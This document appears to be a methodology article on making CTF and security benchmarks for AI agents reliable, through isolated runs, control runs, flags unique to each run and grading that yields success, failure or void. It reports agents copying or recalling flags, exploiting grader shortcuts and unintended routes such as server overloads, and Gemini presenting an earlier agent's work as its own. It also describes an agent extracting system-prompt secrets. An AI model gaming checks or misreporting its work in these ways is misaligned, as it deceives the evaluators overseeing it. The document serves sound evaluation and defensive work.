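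Shuffling the order of the runs can reveal unforeseen ways that state carries over between them. If the resets work, an agent should do equally well whether its run comes first or fortieth. The evaluator repeats a batch in random order, shuffling both agents and challenges, and compares the results of early and late runs. Chen applied a related test to deliberately defective graders, checking whether verdicts changed with the order of scoring. This was the only one of eight checks to catch graders whose verdicts depended on a cache left by earlier gradings.

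Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If the true success rate is 20% and leftover state raises it to 30% in the second half of a batch, the evaluator needs about 290 runs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Results also vary without any leak. When Nguyen reran an unchanged agent on the same 128 tasks, its success rate changed by 1.17 percentage points. Shuffling can't detect a flag in the image because the flag helps every run equally.

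### An agent that does nothing and a reference solution

Two control runs check every step from the environment to the verdict. An agent that does nothing must fail, and the author's reference solution must succeed.

| Agent that does nothing | Reference solution | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The expected result: someone can solve the challenge, and the grader doesn't reward inactivity |
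| Succeeds | Succeeds | The grader accepts everything, or counts evidence that was there at the start |
| Fails | Fails | The target is down, the answer key is out of date, or the solution no longer fits the target |
| Succeeds | Fails | The grader is reading another run's result, or its logic is reversed |

Nguyen ran both controls on 481 coding tasks. On every task, the reference repair succeeded and an empty repair failed. This result required selection, because only 579 of the 653 tasks in the source collection loaded in the harness and gave the right result for both controls.

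A single control run with an inactive agent would have exposed Chen's grading error before 4,320 runs went through the faulty procedure. When Chen constructed a run in which the agent only said goodbye and changed nothing in the database, the procedure passed the final database state.

In Chen's experiment with defective graders, the control for unearned success, which included an inactive agent and an agent that gave the required answers without doing the required work, made 15 detections that no other check made. The reference solution made none that the other checks missed. Evaluators should still keep the reference solution, because Chen designed the defects and they were faults in graders, not broken targets. If the library server has crashed, the inactive agent fails as it should, and only the reference solution reveals the fault.

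The reference solution also helps to interpret a score of zero. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A very hard CTF challenge could produce the same result, and difficulty is a much more plausible explanation if the reference solution runs successfully.

An agent that does nothing won't find a flag in its own working folder, because it never reads the files there. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of production machine-learning tasks, uses a stricter control, accepting a task only if a plausible but incomplete solution fails for the intended reason. A CTF evaluator could write a script that reads every file in the sandbox and submits anything shaped like a flag, without contacting the site. If that script succeeds, the challenge can be solved without an attack.

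The reference solution should be the first control to run, because it can leave the flag behind. The harness then resets everything and runs the inactive agent and the file-reading script, which could score if the reset missed something the solution left. Evaluators can repeat the controls during a long batch and at its end. If one gives the wrong result, every run since the last correct control is in doubt.

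### Parallel sessions in the Nevan study

Parallel sessions can interfere with each other through the harness's own records. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had to guard against this in Nevan, the study reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They placed a flag in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, of each of 363 language models. An AI agent tried to persuade each model to reveal the flag, and succeeded with 296.

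The harness keeps a queue of models that the agent has not yet beaten. If two sessions read the same queue, captured flags from different models, and each wrote back a copy without the model it had beaten, the later write would restore the model that the other session had removed. To prevent this, each session takes an exclusive lock before it reads the queue and holds the lock until it has written the new version. The harness never overwrites an earlier snapshot of the queue, and it switches to the new one in a single step, so no session can read a half-written file.

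Each conversation has an identifier built from the technique, the model name and the time. The harness records every message in a ledger, a database that saves each entry either completely or not at all, even if the program crashes. It records errors from the model's provider as errors and never counts them as captures. Each queue snapshot has a separate file containing its hash, which the harness checks whenever it reads the snapshot. This check detects accidental damage, but not an edit by someone who also updates the hash.

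These measures protect the records but don't make the runs independent. The agent kept notes on techniques for later use, and a model left the queue as soon as one technique had worked on it, so later techniques were tried only on the more resistant models. That is fine for finding any technique that works, but as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, the counts can't show which technique works best.

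The flag and the ledger were also in a folder that the agent was only told not to open. The researchers reviewed every session's transcript and found that no capture used the folder. All the models shared one flag, whereas a separate flag for each run would have tied each captured string to a single conversation. The harness did remove the flag from every reply before the agent saw the reply.

### When a messy start is legitimate

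One objection to resetting the environment is that real attackers rarely work on a clean system. They find old accounts, crowded logs, abandoned files and sometimes the traces of other intruders. An agent that does well only on a freshly built server may be less capable than its score suggests.

The objection justifies testing agents on used systems, but not letting earlier runs create the mess by accident. A messy starting state is legitimate if someone designs it, records it and makes it identical for every run. The library challenge, for example, could start every run with the same former employee's account and the same year of visitor logs. The evaluator would report results from this version separately from the score on the clean version.

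Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for coding agents in *SWE-Residual*. They first had three other agents attempt tasks from two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and kept the attempts that the agent declared complete although hidden tests still failed. Human reviewers removed attempts that were incoherent or had inconsistent tests. Each remaining attempt provided a starting state that looked finished but wasn't.

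DeepSWE tasks consist of changes to a code repository, so Li and colleagues apply the earlier agent's changes to a clean copy. Terminal-Bench tasks can change a whole machine, so the researchers replay the earlier agent's commands in a new environment and save a checkpoint of the result, including running programs. Every evaluated agent starts from its own copy of the checked state and receives the original request, with no indication that the earlier attempt failed.

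They also check that each reconstructed state is usable and that the hidden tests still return a valid failure, which serves as a do-nothing control. Of 207 states that had passed human review, 198 passed these checks. In three cases the reconstruction failed, in three the environment was unusable, and in three the tests gave no valid verdict or the state no longer failed. A recorded history evidently doesn't guarantee that the state can be recreated. Replaying the commands for every run would repeat that risk, while copying one checked result avoids it.

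The five evaluated agents did much worse from these states than from a clean start on the same tasks. Their success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench, though the latter figures cover only 21 tasks. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 17.8 points higher than Qwen-3.8-Flash from a clean start but 15.2 points lower from the inherited state. With a clean start, 21 points separated the best agent from the worst, and four of the five agents lost more than that when they started from the inherited state.

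Li and colleagues attribute much of the drop to acceptance bias, their term for agents treating the inherited work as a guide to what remains instead of checking it against the request. In 59% to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents could pass most of those tests when they began from a clean state. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the existing changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without changing a file, describing the earlier agent's work as its own.

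It is unknown whether CTF agents would show the same bias. An inherited attack script might mislead one agent and save another an hour's work. But if inherited state can reverse a ranking when researchers control it, it is hard to defend a comparison in which each agent inherits different state by accident.

A single fixed leftover state still represents only one kind of used system. Li and colleagues partly address this by including up to three starting states for a task and averaging the results, so that each task counts equally. They also selected failed attempts, which CTF evaluators could do too, because an earlier agent that never reached the flag can't have left a captured one in its notes or shell history.

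## Giving every run its own flag

The flag in the library challenge is the same in every run, so the string doesn't show whether the agent got it from the database, an earlier run's notes, a published write-up of the solution, or its training. If the harness puts a different flag in the target for each run, each flag can be traced to its run.

Models can memorise flags. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models the descriptions of reverse-engineering challenges without the compiled programs that a solver would have to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 still reproduced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, a competition for school students. The reported percentages fit a set of 27 challenges, so this was probably two flags. No model reproduced a complete flag from NYU CTF Bench.

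Published solutions don't always raise scores, though. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that had none, and models tended to do worse on the ones with solutions. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to harder challenges, so the comparison doesn't rule out that models recalled some of the solutions.

### Individual flags in human competitions

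Competition organisers have given different flags to different teams to catch those that copy from each other. Burket, Chapman and colleagues describe in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* how they did this in picoCTF 2014, which had 3,185 eligible teams. For ten challenges they generated 100 versions, each with its own flag, and assigned the versions to teams at random. A team that submitted the flag from a version it had not received had probably copied it.

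They found 1,081 such submissions among 127,412 (0.84%), made by 460 teams. The method missed copying between teams with the same version, but any two teams had only a 1% chance of sharing one. The flags also helped trace leaks. After a player posted video solutions that included `flag_2238`, attempts to use that flag on other versions rose sharply.

Guessable flags weaken this evidence. In one challenge the answer was the title of a Disney song, so a team that guessed wrongly might name the song that was the answer to another version of the challenge, without having copied anything. That challenge accounted for 165 of the 530 cases of apparent sharing.

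Competition software differs in whether it can detect copied flags. *Flag providers*, documentation for the competition platform rCTF, describes a random flag for each team and challenge. If a team submits another team's flag, the platform accepts it but records the solve as cheated. OWASP Juice Shop's *Hosting a CTF event*, a guide to running competitions on a deliberately insecure web shop, tells organisers to use the same secret key for every team's copy of the shop. The score server can then check that a flag is genuine, but not whose copy it came from.

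### Constructing the flag

An evaluator can generate a per-run flag with a keyed hash, a function that combines a message with a secret key and returns a string that nobody can feasibly predict without the key. HMAC is a standard function of this kind. The flag is

$$F = \mathrm{Trunc}_{128}\left(\mathrm{HMAC}_K(r, c, n)\right)$$

where $K$ is the secret key, $r$ identifies the run, $c$ identifies the challenge, $n$ is a new random value, and $\mathrm{Trunc}_{128}$ keeps the first 128 bits of the result. For the library challenge, the procedure is as follows:

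1. Before the first run, the evaluator generates $K$ and stores it outside every sandbox and target.
2. After each reset, the harness draws 128 random bits from the operating system's secure generator. It records them as $n$, together with $r$ and $c$.
3. The harness computes the hash, keeps 128 bits and writes them as 32 hexadecimal digits. The result might be `flag{3f9a6c0e81d24b7795ce0a4418b2d6f1}`.
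4. As the target starts, the harness writes this flag into the only row of `staff_notes`. The source code in the agent's sandbox still has the placeholder.
5. The harness sends the flag to the grader over a connection that the sandbox can't reach. It also keeps the flag out of the sandbox's settings, mounted folders and start-up logs.
6. The harness confirms, from outside the sandbox, that the database contains the new flag, and then lets the agent begin.

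Burket and colleagues used a simpler method for most of their generated challenges. Each flag was a hash of the version number and a secret for that problem, so the generator and the grader could each compute the flag without looking it up.

A random 128-bit string would be just as hard to guess, but the hash lets anyone with the key later recompute the flag from the run's record and check that the two belong together. The random value keeps flags distinct if the harness restarts and reuses a run number. At this length, the chance that any two of a million runs share a flag is below one in $10^{26}$.

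### Four verdicts

The grader can now compare the submitted string with this run's flag, the flags of other runs and the original public flags.

| The submitted string is | Likely explanation | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| This run's flag | The agent obtained it from this run's environment | Counts a success if the route to the flag was valid |
| Another run's flag | Information leaked between runs | Marks the run void and looks for the leak |
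| The original public flag | The model recalled it, or the agent looked it up | Gives no credit, and checks the target for an old copy |
| No known flag | The agent guessed or invented it | Records a failure |

If an agent submits a flag from another run, the environment failed to keep the two runs separate. Counting this as the agent's failure would be unfair, because the agent may have stopped working once it found what looked like the answer. The flag also identifies the run that leaked it. The likely cause is a faulty reset if that run had already finished, or a shared service if it was still in progress. The evaluator should keep the flags from old batches, because a storage volume that nobody deleted may still hold one from last month. If that flag is no longer on the grader's list, the agent will appear to have made it up.

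The list of public flags should cover the whole benchmark, because a model may recall a flag that belongs to a different challenge. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which an agent had to submit flags without solving the tasks, and for one task it submitted another task's flag. An ordinary grader would mark that answer wrong without detecting the evidence of memorisation.

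Sometimes an agent carries out a genuine attack but submits the public flag, because the harness replaced one copy of the flag and missed another. Running the author's solution beforehand should reveal the missed copy if the evaluator checks that the solution returns the new flag.

A string that matches no known flag may also be a damaged copy of the right one. An agent that gets 31 of 32 digits right did not guess them, so a person should review near matches. The grader can also cause the damage. In one picoCTF challenge, code meant to remove formatting also cut a final "t" or "d" from submissions, which affected about one in thirteen versions of the challenge.

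With fixed flags, people have to do some of this sorting by hand. Milner and colleagues had human reviewers examine 127 flags that appeared in an agent's reasoning but not in any output from the environment. The reviewers concluded that agents had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from training. They attributed one to a leak and one to a guess, and couldn't classify the last. If each run had used its own flag, a string comparison would have separated the recalled flags from the ones agents worked out.

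### Repeatable seeds and unpredictable flags

CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on real web applications, originally had secrets written into its code. In version 2.0, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with secrets that the containers generate at run time from a seed, a configurable value that determines what the secrets are. They made the change in case the old secrets had entered the training data of new models. They don't report measuring its effect on scores.

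The same seed produces the same secrets, so an engineer can repeat a run to reproduce a fault. But if an evaluator uses one seed for every run, the secrets don't change, and a secret left behind by one run will work in the next. If the generator's code is public, an agent that learns the seed could also compute the secrets without attacking anything. Shao and colleagues list predictable generators among the weaknesses that can make a score misleading, and cite a report from another benchmark, EdgeBench, that agents overfit to seeds its judge reused.

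An evaluator can avoid this conflict by treating the flag separately from the rest of the challenge. A recorded seed can determine the library's catalogue, user accounts and page layout, while the flag depends on a new random value for each run. Nobody can predict the flag in advance, but the evaluator can reconstruct it afterwards from the stored value and the key. (A later replay of the agent's exploit should use a new flag.)

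Changing other values along with the flag can also catch copied attack details. *ExploitBench* (2026) grades some capabilities over three rounds, each with new random values and a different memory layout. An attack program that contains a memory address copied from a write-up will fail when the address changes. The benchmark's reviewers found 429 programs with such fixed values, and none received credit.

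*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to training. It generates practice scenarios from deterministic seeds, but draws the values for training and internal testing from separate pools, so an agent can't pass the internal test just by remembering values from training.

### New challenges instead of new flags

Live competitions also keep old answers out of a test, because their challenges have no published solutions yet. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to enter AI agents in live competitions, and used it in five of them in July and August 2025. The agents solved 14.4% of the challenges on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in live competitions, averaged over GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each running in two agent frameworks. A challenge counted as solved if the agent succeeded in any of up to three attempts, each with a budget of about $3. These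 models are well behind the current ones, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how today's agents would do.

The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and community votes, and players treat this weight as a rough measure of difficulty. The average weight was 39.64 for the live events and 31.64 for those in NYU CTF Bench.

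Lee and colleagues also tried to measure memorisation by telling an agent not to use prior knowledge of the assignment. Across two models, the agent's successes on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence about memorisation because the instruction may have discouraged the agent from using legitimate security knowledge, and a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorised. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten.

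The success rate nearly doubled in the web-search experiment, but the prompt required the agent to begin by searching for techniques and solutions. The result shows how much an agent can gain when told to search, not how often it would search on its own. Per-run flags would have made the 63 copied flags worthless, but they would not have stopped the other eight cases of cheating, in which the agent used a write-up to solve the challenge. Some of the agents that copied flags might also have followed a write-up instead.

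CTFusion doesn't give each run its own flag. All the agents share one team account to avoid crowding the public scoreboard. The software forwards the first correct answer to the competition and checks later answers itself. Each agent works in its own container and sees only its own progress. But if one agent's flag reached another, an evaluator couldn't tell from the string, because both agents are looking for the same flag. An evaluator who wants protection against both memorised answers and leaks between runs needs new challenges and per-run flags.

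### Rebuilds, known methods and exposed flags

Giving each run its own flag is easy when the flag is a database row or a separate file. ForAllSecure's *The Motivation And Design Behind Autogenerated Challenges* describes a picoCTF template that compiles a vulnerable program and creates a protected flag file for it. A harness could change that file without recompiling the program. But in many reverse-engineering challenges the flag is part of the compiled program, and in many cryptography challenges it is inside an encrypted message. The harness then has to recompile the program or encrypt a new message for every run. That program or message must also be in the agent's sandbox, because the task is to recover the flag from it.

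Burket and colleagues found that generating challenges on demand became a bottleneck as the number of players grew, so they prepared a pool of versions in advance. They manually set up challenges that had live services. An evaluator could also use a prepared pool, but should discard each version after one run.

Rebuilding a challenge can also change its difficulty. One picoCTF challenge encrypted its message with a key chosen at random from 256 possibilities. In one of the 100 versions the key was zero, which left the message unencrypted, so teams could copy the flag. The reference solution would presumably have worked on this version too, so running it would not have revealed the problem. A control that searches the files for anything in the flag format would have caught the unencrypted flag.

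A new flag also doesn't stop an agent from reusing a known method. A model that remembers how someone solved the library challenge, or an agent that finds an earlier run's attack script, can repeat the attack and retrieve the new flag. Changing a challenge's description gives some indication of how much a model depends on familiar material. When Benkraouda and colleagues renamed NYU CTF Bench challenges that GPT-5 had already solved, it failed 30% of them. But each result came from a single attempt, and they retested only challenges it had solved the first time, so some of those failures would probably have happened without the renaming.

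Finally, a per-run flag shows which run it came from but not how the agent got it. If the harness leaves the new flag in a public folder on the library site, an agent can read it there and be marked correct without attacking anything. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, therefore adds a second condition. It generates a flag for each target environment but counts an attempt as successful only if another AI agent also approves the full record of what the attacker did.

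## How graders mistake old, accidental or missing evidence for a result

Per-run flags don't help with the many attacks that end in something other than a secret, such as a server that stops responding or an account that shouldn't exist. For these, the grader has to judge from the target or its logs whether the attack worked. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of evidence. Its agents can succeed by reaching any of eight standard goals, including taking the application offline and changing its database.

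Suppose the library challenge has a second version without a flag. In this version, the agent must use the flaw in the search box to gain an administrator account on the library's website. The table compares the evidence available in the two versions.

| What the grader reads | Example | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submitted string | The flag from `staff_notes` | The agent has the secret | The secret may have leaked |
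| The target's state | A new administrator in the accounts table | The effect exists | It may be older than the run, or have another cause |
| A log | A search request that contains query code | Someone sent the request | The request may be old, or may have done nothing |

An agent is very unlikely to produce a long secret by accident. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench challenge, some of them in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. A server, by contrast, can stop responding for dozens of reasons.

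### Effects older than the run

If an earlier agent created an administrator account called `helper` and the reset missed it, a grader that looks for any administrator besides the librarian will find `helper` before the next agent sends a request. The grader should list the administrators after the reset and before the agent starts, and credit only an account that isn't on the list. If the success condition is already true at that point, the run can't produce a meaningful verdict, and the harness should stop.

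Several of CVE-Bench's original graders start by saving the time of the administrator's last login and a checksum, a number computed from the contents of a database table. They count a later change in either one as a successful attack. Some of the checksums cover a table that only an administrator can alter, so an ordinary visit to the site doesn't change them.

If the grader saves these values while the application is still loading its data, the rest of the loading may look like an attack. One of the original graders avoided this race by using a checksum computed beforehand from a fresh database. But if an update changed the table's initial data, every run would start with a mismatch, and an agent that did nothing would pass.

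Evaluators can also make the effect itself unique to each run, as they can with a flag. The harness could generate a random username for each run, such as `reader-7f3a9c`, and tell the agent to create an administrator with that name. An account left by an earlier agent would have a different name. As with a flag, though, the name wouldn't show how the agent created the account.

Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist that a grader accept every state a successful attack can produce. In the library challenge, the agent might promote an existing reader to administrator instead of adding an account, and a grader that only counts accounts would miss this. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking parts of the system the attack should leave alone. An agent that emptied the accounts table before adding itself would pass a check for its own name, even though it had locked out every other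 user.

### Effects with another cause

A change during the run may be unrelated to the flaw the challenge is meant to test. CAISI found several such cases in its internal version of CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks, some of them private. One task required GPT-4o to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with random data instead, and the grader gave it credit when the server stopped responding.

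Claude Opus 4, o1, o3 and o4-mini also produced the required effects without using the specified flaw. Several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that the main problem was task design rather than one model's behavior.

GPT-4o did take the server offline, so the run is good evidence that the agent can disrupt this server, but it isn't evidence that the agent can exploit the specified flaw, which is what CVE-Bench is meant to test. An overload also depends on how much traffic the server can handle, so the same agent might fail against a larger machine. To rule out an overload, an evaluator could limit traffic from the sandbox to a level the server can easily handle.

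In CVE-Bench's outbound-request tasks, agents could contact the forbidden server themselves instead of making the web application do it. Zhu and colleagues noticed this because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this purpose, kept succeeding on a complex task that required building a malicious web server. In version 2.0, the forbidden server accepts traffic only from the web application. The change affects three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

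A request from the application doesn't show which flaw caused it. LoLLMS, an application used in several of the challenges, has more than one known flaw in the same version, so an agent could solve one challenge with a flaw that belongs to another. Zhu and colleagues disabled or restricted different features in each challenge's copy so that an agent can't use all the flaws in any one copy. In another challenge, they closed an administration page that attackers could open without a password. Removing the other routes before the run is often easier than working out afterwards which one the agent took.

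### Log entries for attacks that did nothing

In a time-based SQL injection, an attacker who can't see the results of a query makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is correct. The attacker times the responses to work out a hidden value piece by piece. The original CVE-Bench graders looked for the pause command in the database's log.

Databases often skip parts of a query that can't affect the result. If a query asks for rows that meet two conditions and a row fails the first, the database may not check the second. An agent could put the pause command in the second condition, and the command would appear in the log even if the database never ran it.

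In version 2.0, nine tasks now require the agent to extract data from a particular column. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The extracted value is in effect a flag, so the evaluator also has to keep it from leaking and change it between runs.

The stricter check may have excluded two groups of agents. Some had written a pause command that never ran. Others may have made the database pause but failed to read the value from the response times. Agents in the second group would have found a working injection, which is part of the skill, without finishing the task. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many agents were in each group.

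Graders for two other tasks had treated a failed login as a success. This mistake is easy to make when a log records every attempt, because a new entry shows only that someone tried to log in. The grader has to check whether the log shows that the login succeeded, and preferably also whether the account can now open a page that requires a login.

### What the 32.5% and the 33% measure

In their checklist paper, Zhu and colleagues write that applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of performance by 33% in absolute terms, and that cybersecurity experts confirmed this. The 33% is for the whole checklist, while the 32.5% is the largest fall after the change to the database check, so the descriptions don't establish that the two are the same measurement. But the 33% may be the 32.5% rounded up, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmations and wrong to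 add them together.

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, nine of which are database tasks. An agent that solved all nine before the change and none afterwards would have lost only 22.5 percentage points from its overall success rate. The three outbound-request tasks could account for at most 7.5 points. The reported falls of 32.5% and 10% must therefore be relative or refer to a smaller group of tasks, so it would be a mistake to subtract 33 points from an agent's overall score on the original benchmark.

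Shao and colleagues propose a clearer way to report such an effect, which they call the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score obtained through the shortcut, and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. The gap between them ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the paper's paired comparisons. An evaluator who repairs a grader would report both scores for every agent and say which tasks they cover. A phrase such as "up to 32.5%" gives only the largest fall, which is likely to be well above the average.

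### Charges for actions that never happened

A grader that counts requests instead of effects can also lower a score. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes a case from CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network in which a team of AI agents defends against a scripted attacker. The defenders lose points when users can't work or the attacker does damage, so scores are negative, and better defenders score closer to zero. One of their actions, Restore, returns a machine to a clean state.

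Some actions take several simulation steps. If a defender orders another action before the previous one finishes, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses one point. The challenge's documented agent observations don't show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on them must track how long its own actions take.

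CAGE 4's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid the problem because their developers added code that reads the busy signal directly. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran the defenders again. KEEP lost a further 99.58 points per episode, almost all of it from penalties for Restores that never ran. H-MARL Expert lost a further 145.98 points, more than doubling its loss of about 136. The simulator had executed the same actions at every step in both runs, so the network's defence had not changed.

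The charge can also hide a defender's strengths. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule-based defender and found that 65.2% of its Restores were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. It also restored more machines that needed it. But when it sent orders without waiting for agents to become free, it finished 333 points behind KEEP, again mostly because of the charge. When it waited, the difference between their scores was too small to measure reliably.

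Even a Restore that runs loses the defender a point, and the reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty. It made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss in the standard setting and about 40 of the 51 points that separated KEEP from H-MARL Expert. The penalty may well be reasonable, because it discourages a defender from restoring everything all the time, but readers who don't know about it will probably attribute most of the gap between the two defenders to how well each protects the network.

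CAGE 4 is not a CTF benchmark, and Rice and colleagues limit their findings to it. Still, the same error can occur in a CTF harness if it drops a command, for example because the previous one is still running, and logs it as executed. Their instrument records the executed action at every step and, depending on the test, also the instruction the simulator received and the true state of the network. In the library challenge, the corresponding records would be the agent's command, the request that reached the web server, and the resulting change in the database.

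### Credit and failure without evidence

Sometimes a grader awards credit even though the agent has produced nothing. The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks because it hadn't changed the ticket. According to Zhu and colleagues, it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did.

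A security challenge can have the same weakness if success means that something didn't happen. Suppose an agent must keep the library site online during an attack, and the program that launches the attack fails to start. The site stays online, so the agent passes even if it did nothing. The grader should also require evidence that the attack took place.

Shao and colleagues point out that an invalid scoring procedure can produce a misleading score even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. A search for suspicious commands won't find these cases, because the agent may not have run any.

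A harness can also record missing evidence as a failed attack. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that this happened when some CVE-Bench graders crashed. After a crash, the grading service returns an error page instead of a verdict. The harness finds no success on that page, so it records the run exactly as it would if the attack hadn't worked.

Bulanek describes three grading faults. The LoLLMS grader crashed if the attack had left behind a dead process that the system still listed. Another check opened a command shell on the target, which loaded start-up files. If an attacker had changed one of those files, the check could hang until the service stopped it after 120 seconds. Some checks had no time limit, and one grading step hung for hours. Bulanek reproduced the first fault without an AI agent. The grader passed the reference solution on a fresh target, but failed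 it when he added a dead process and graded again, even though the attack had achieved its goal both times.

If he is right, the errors tend to lower scores, because a successful attack is more likely than a failed one to cause the kind of damage that crashes the grader. An unsuccessful agent usually leaves the target undisturbed and gets a correct verdict. Bulanek puts the best published result on CVE-Bench at roughly 13%, or about five of the 40 tasks, so each success recorded as a failure would lower the score by 2.5 percentage points.

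Bulanek's account calls for caution, partly because he founded Penetrify, which sells automated security tests, and found the problem while evaluating an agent. He says he reported the faults to the benchmark's developers and proposed repairs, but he doesn't include a reply from them. The first fault also depends on the benchmark version, since an earlier version of the LoLLMS grader doesn't contain the code he blames.

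Bulanek has stronger evidence that the grader can crash than that the affected runs deserved credit. On one LoLLMS task, the grader returned no verdict in two separate runs in which the agent had reported serious vulnerabilities. Those reports don't establish that the agent reached one of the eight goals. Bulanek mentions runs on other LoLLMS tasks in which the agent found a vulnerability but reached no goal, and the grader correctly recorded a failure. He doesn't offer a corrected score, and recommends stopping a run for inspection when the grader hits an error.

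### Success, failure or void

A grader that can only return success or failure usually records its own errors as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, estimate how common this is in another field. They reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on.

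| Finding | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The grader rejected a valid result | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence was insufficient | 5 | 3.3% |

In one broken task, the agent had to read the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected the answer. Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed were wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), but the rate varied widely between benchmarks. They found none among the 24 runs from WorkArena, a test of office workflows. Because they reviewed only recorded failures, they couldn't measure how many recorded successes were wrong. The rates for CTF benchmarks may also be quite different, because a flag leaves less room for disagreement about whether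 an answer is correct.

A CTF grader can separate its own errors from the agent's failures by returning one of three verdicts, success, failure or void. For the library challenge without a flag, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the grader confirms that the site works and lists the administrators. If the site is down, or this run's username is already on the list, the run is void.
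2. During the run, the harness records every change to the accounts table, along with the request that caused it.
3. After the run, the grader looks for an administrator with this run's username. If it finds one, and the account came from a request that exploited the search box, the verdict is success.
4. If every check finishes, the site was available throughout, and the account doesn't exist, the verdict is failure.
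5. If the grader crashes, runs out of time or can't read a record that it needs, the run is void.

If the agent created the account without using the intended flaw, a person should decide how to score the run. An agent that ignored a clear instruction to use the search box has failed. If the instructions allowed any method and the evaluator had left an administration page open by mistake, the run is void, because the agent had no reason to keep looking for the intended flaw after reaching the goal.

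The grader must also decide whether a run counts if the site crashed partway through. If the agent's own attack brought down the library site, the agent's failure to create an account counts, but if the site crashed because the host machine ran out of memory, the run is void. The grader can tell these cases apart only if the harness recorded the site's condition and the agent's requests with synchronized timestamps.

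If the evaluator automatically repeats void runs, an agent could gain an extra attempt by stopping the grader, even by accident. This could happen in CVE-Bench, where some graders run inside the target and an agent that has taken control of the machine could stop them. An agent that failed without stopping the grader would not get another attempt. Moving the grader outside the target removes most of this risk. The evaluator should also inspect every run that became void after the agent started, before deciding how it affects the score.

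## Tracing a flag to the agent's actions

An evaluator who has a correct flag from a clean run still needs to know what the agent did to get it. The evidence is in the transcript, and in August 2026 Milner and colleagues published CTF-ABACUS, a procedure for finding it.

### From a transcript to a label

CTF-ABACUS first turns a run into an ordered list of steps. Each step $e_i$ pairs an action $a_i$, such as a command, with the observation $o_i$ that came back:

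$$T=(e_1,\dots,e_n),\qquad e_i=(a_i,o_i)$$

D-CIPHER, the agent that Milner and colleagues tested, is a team of models in which one plans and hands tasks to the others. CTF-ABACUS inserts the other models' steps at the point where the planner handed over the task, and drops actions that only pass messages within the team. The models' reasoning doesn't count as a step, but CTF-ABACUS keeps it because a flag sometimes appears there first.

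A language model acting as judge then labels each step with a phase and a technique. The phases come from a standard for human penetration testers and run from preparation, through gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities and exploiting them, to what the attacker does after getting in.

The label depends on the first act that genuinely exploits the target, $\xi$, and the first appearance of the flag, $f$, along with the flag's source (the environment, somewhere external, or the agent's own reasoning). A program can find $f$ and the first submission by searching the record, so only $\xi$ requires judgement.

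| Source of the flag's first appearance | Exploiting act before it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Genuine solve |
| Environment | No | Undemonstrated exploit |
| External | Not considered | Looked up |
| Reasoning only | Not considered | Agent reasoning |
| The flag never appears | Not considered | Unsolved |

The label "agent reasoning" covers very different cases, so human reviewers replace it with a more specific one: derived, recalled from training, leaked from elsewhere in the run, guessed, or unclear. A flag is derived if the agent worked it out in its reasoning, for example by decrypting a short message without running code.

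An invented run of the library challenge would look like this:

| Step | Action | Observation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the working folder | The site's source code, with a placeholder flag | Gathering information |
| 2 | Search the site for a known book | An ordinary page of results | Gathering information |
| 3 | Read the code behind the search box | Visitors' text goes straight into the query | Analysing vulnerabilities |
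| 4 | Search for a fragment of query code | The names of both tables | Exploiting |
| 5 | Use the same flaw to read `staff_notes` | A page that contains the flag | Exploiting |
| 6 | Submit the flag | Accepted | None |

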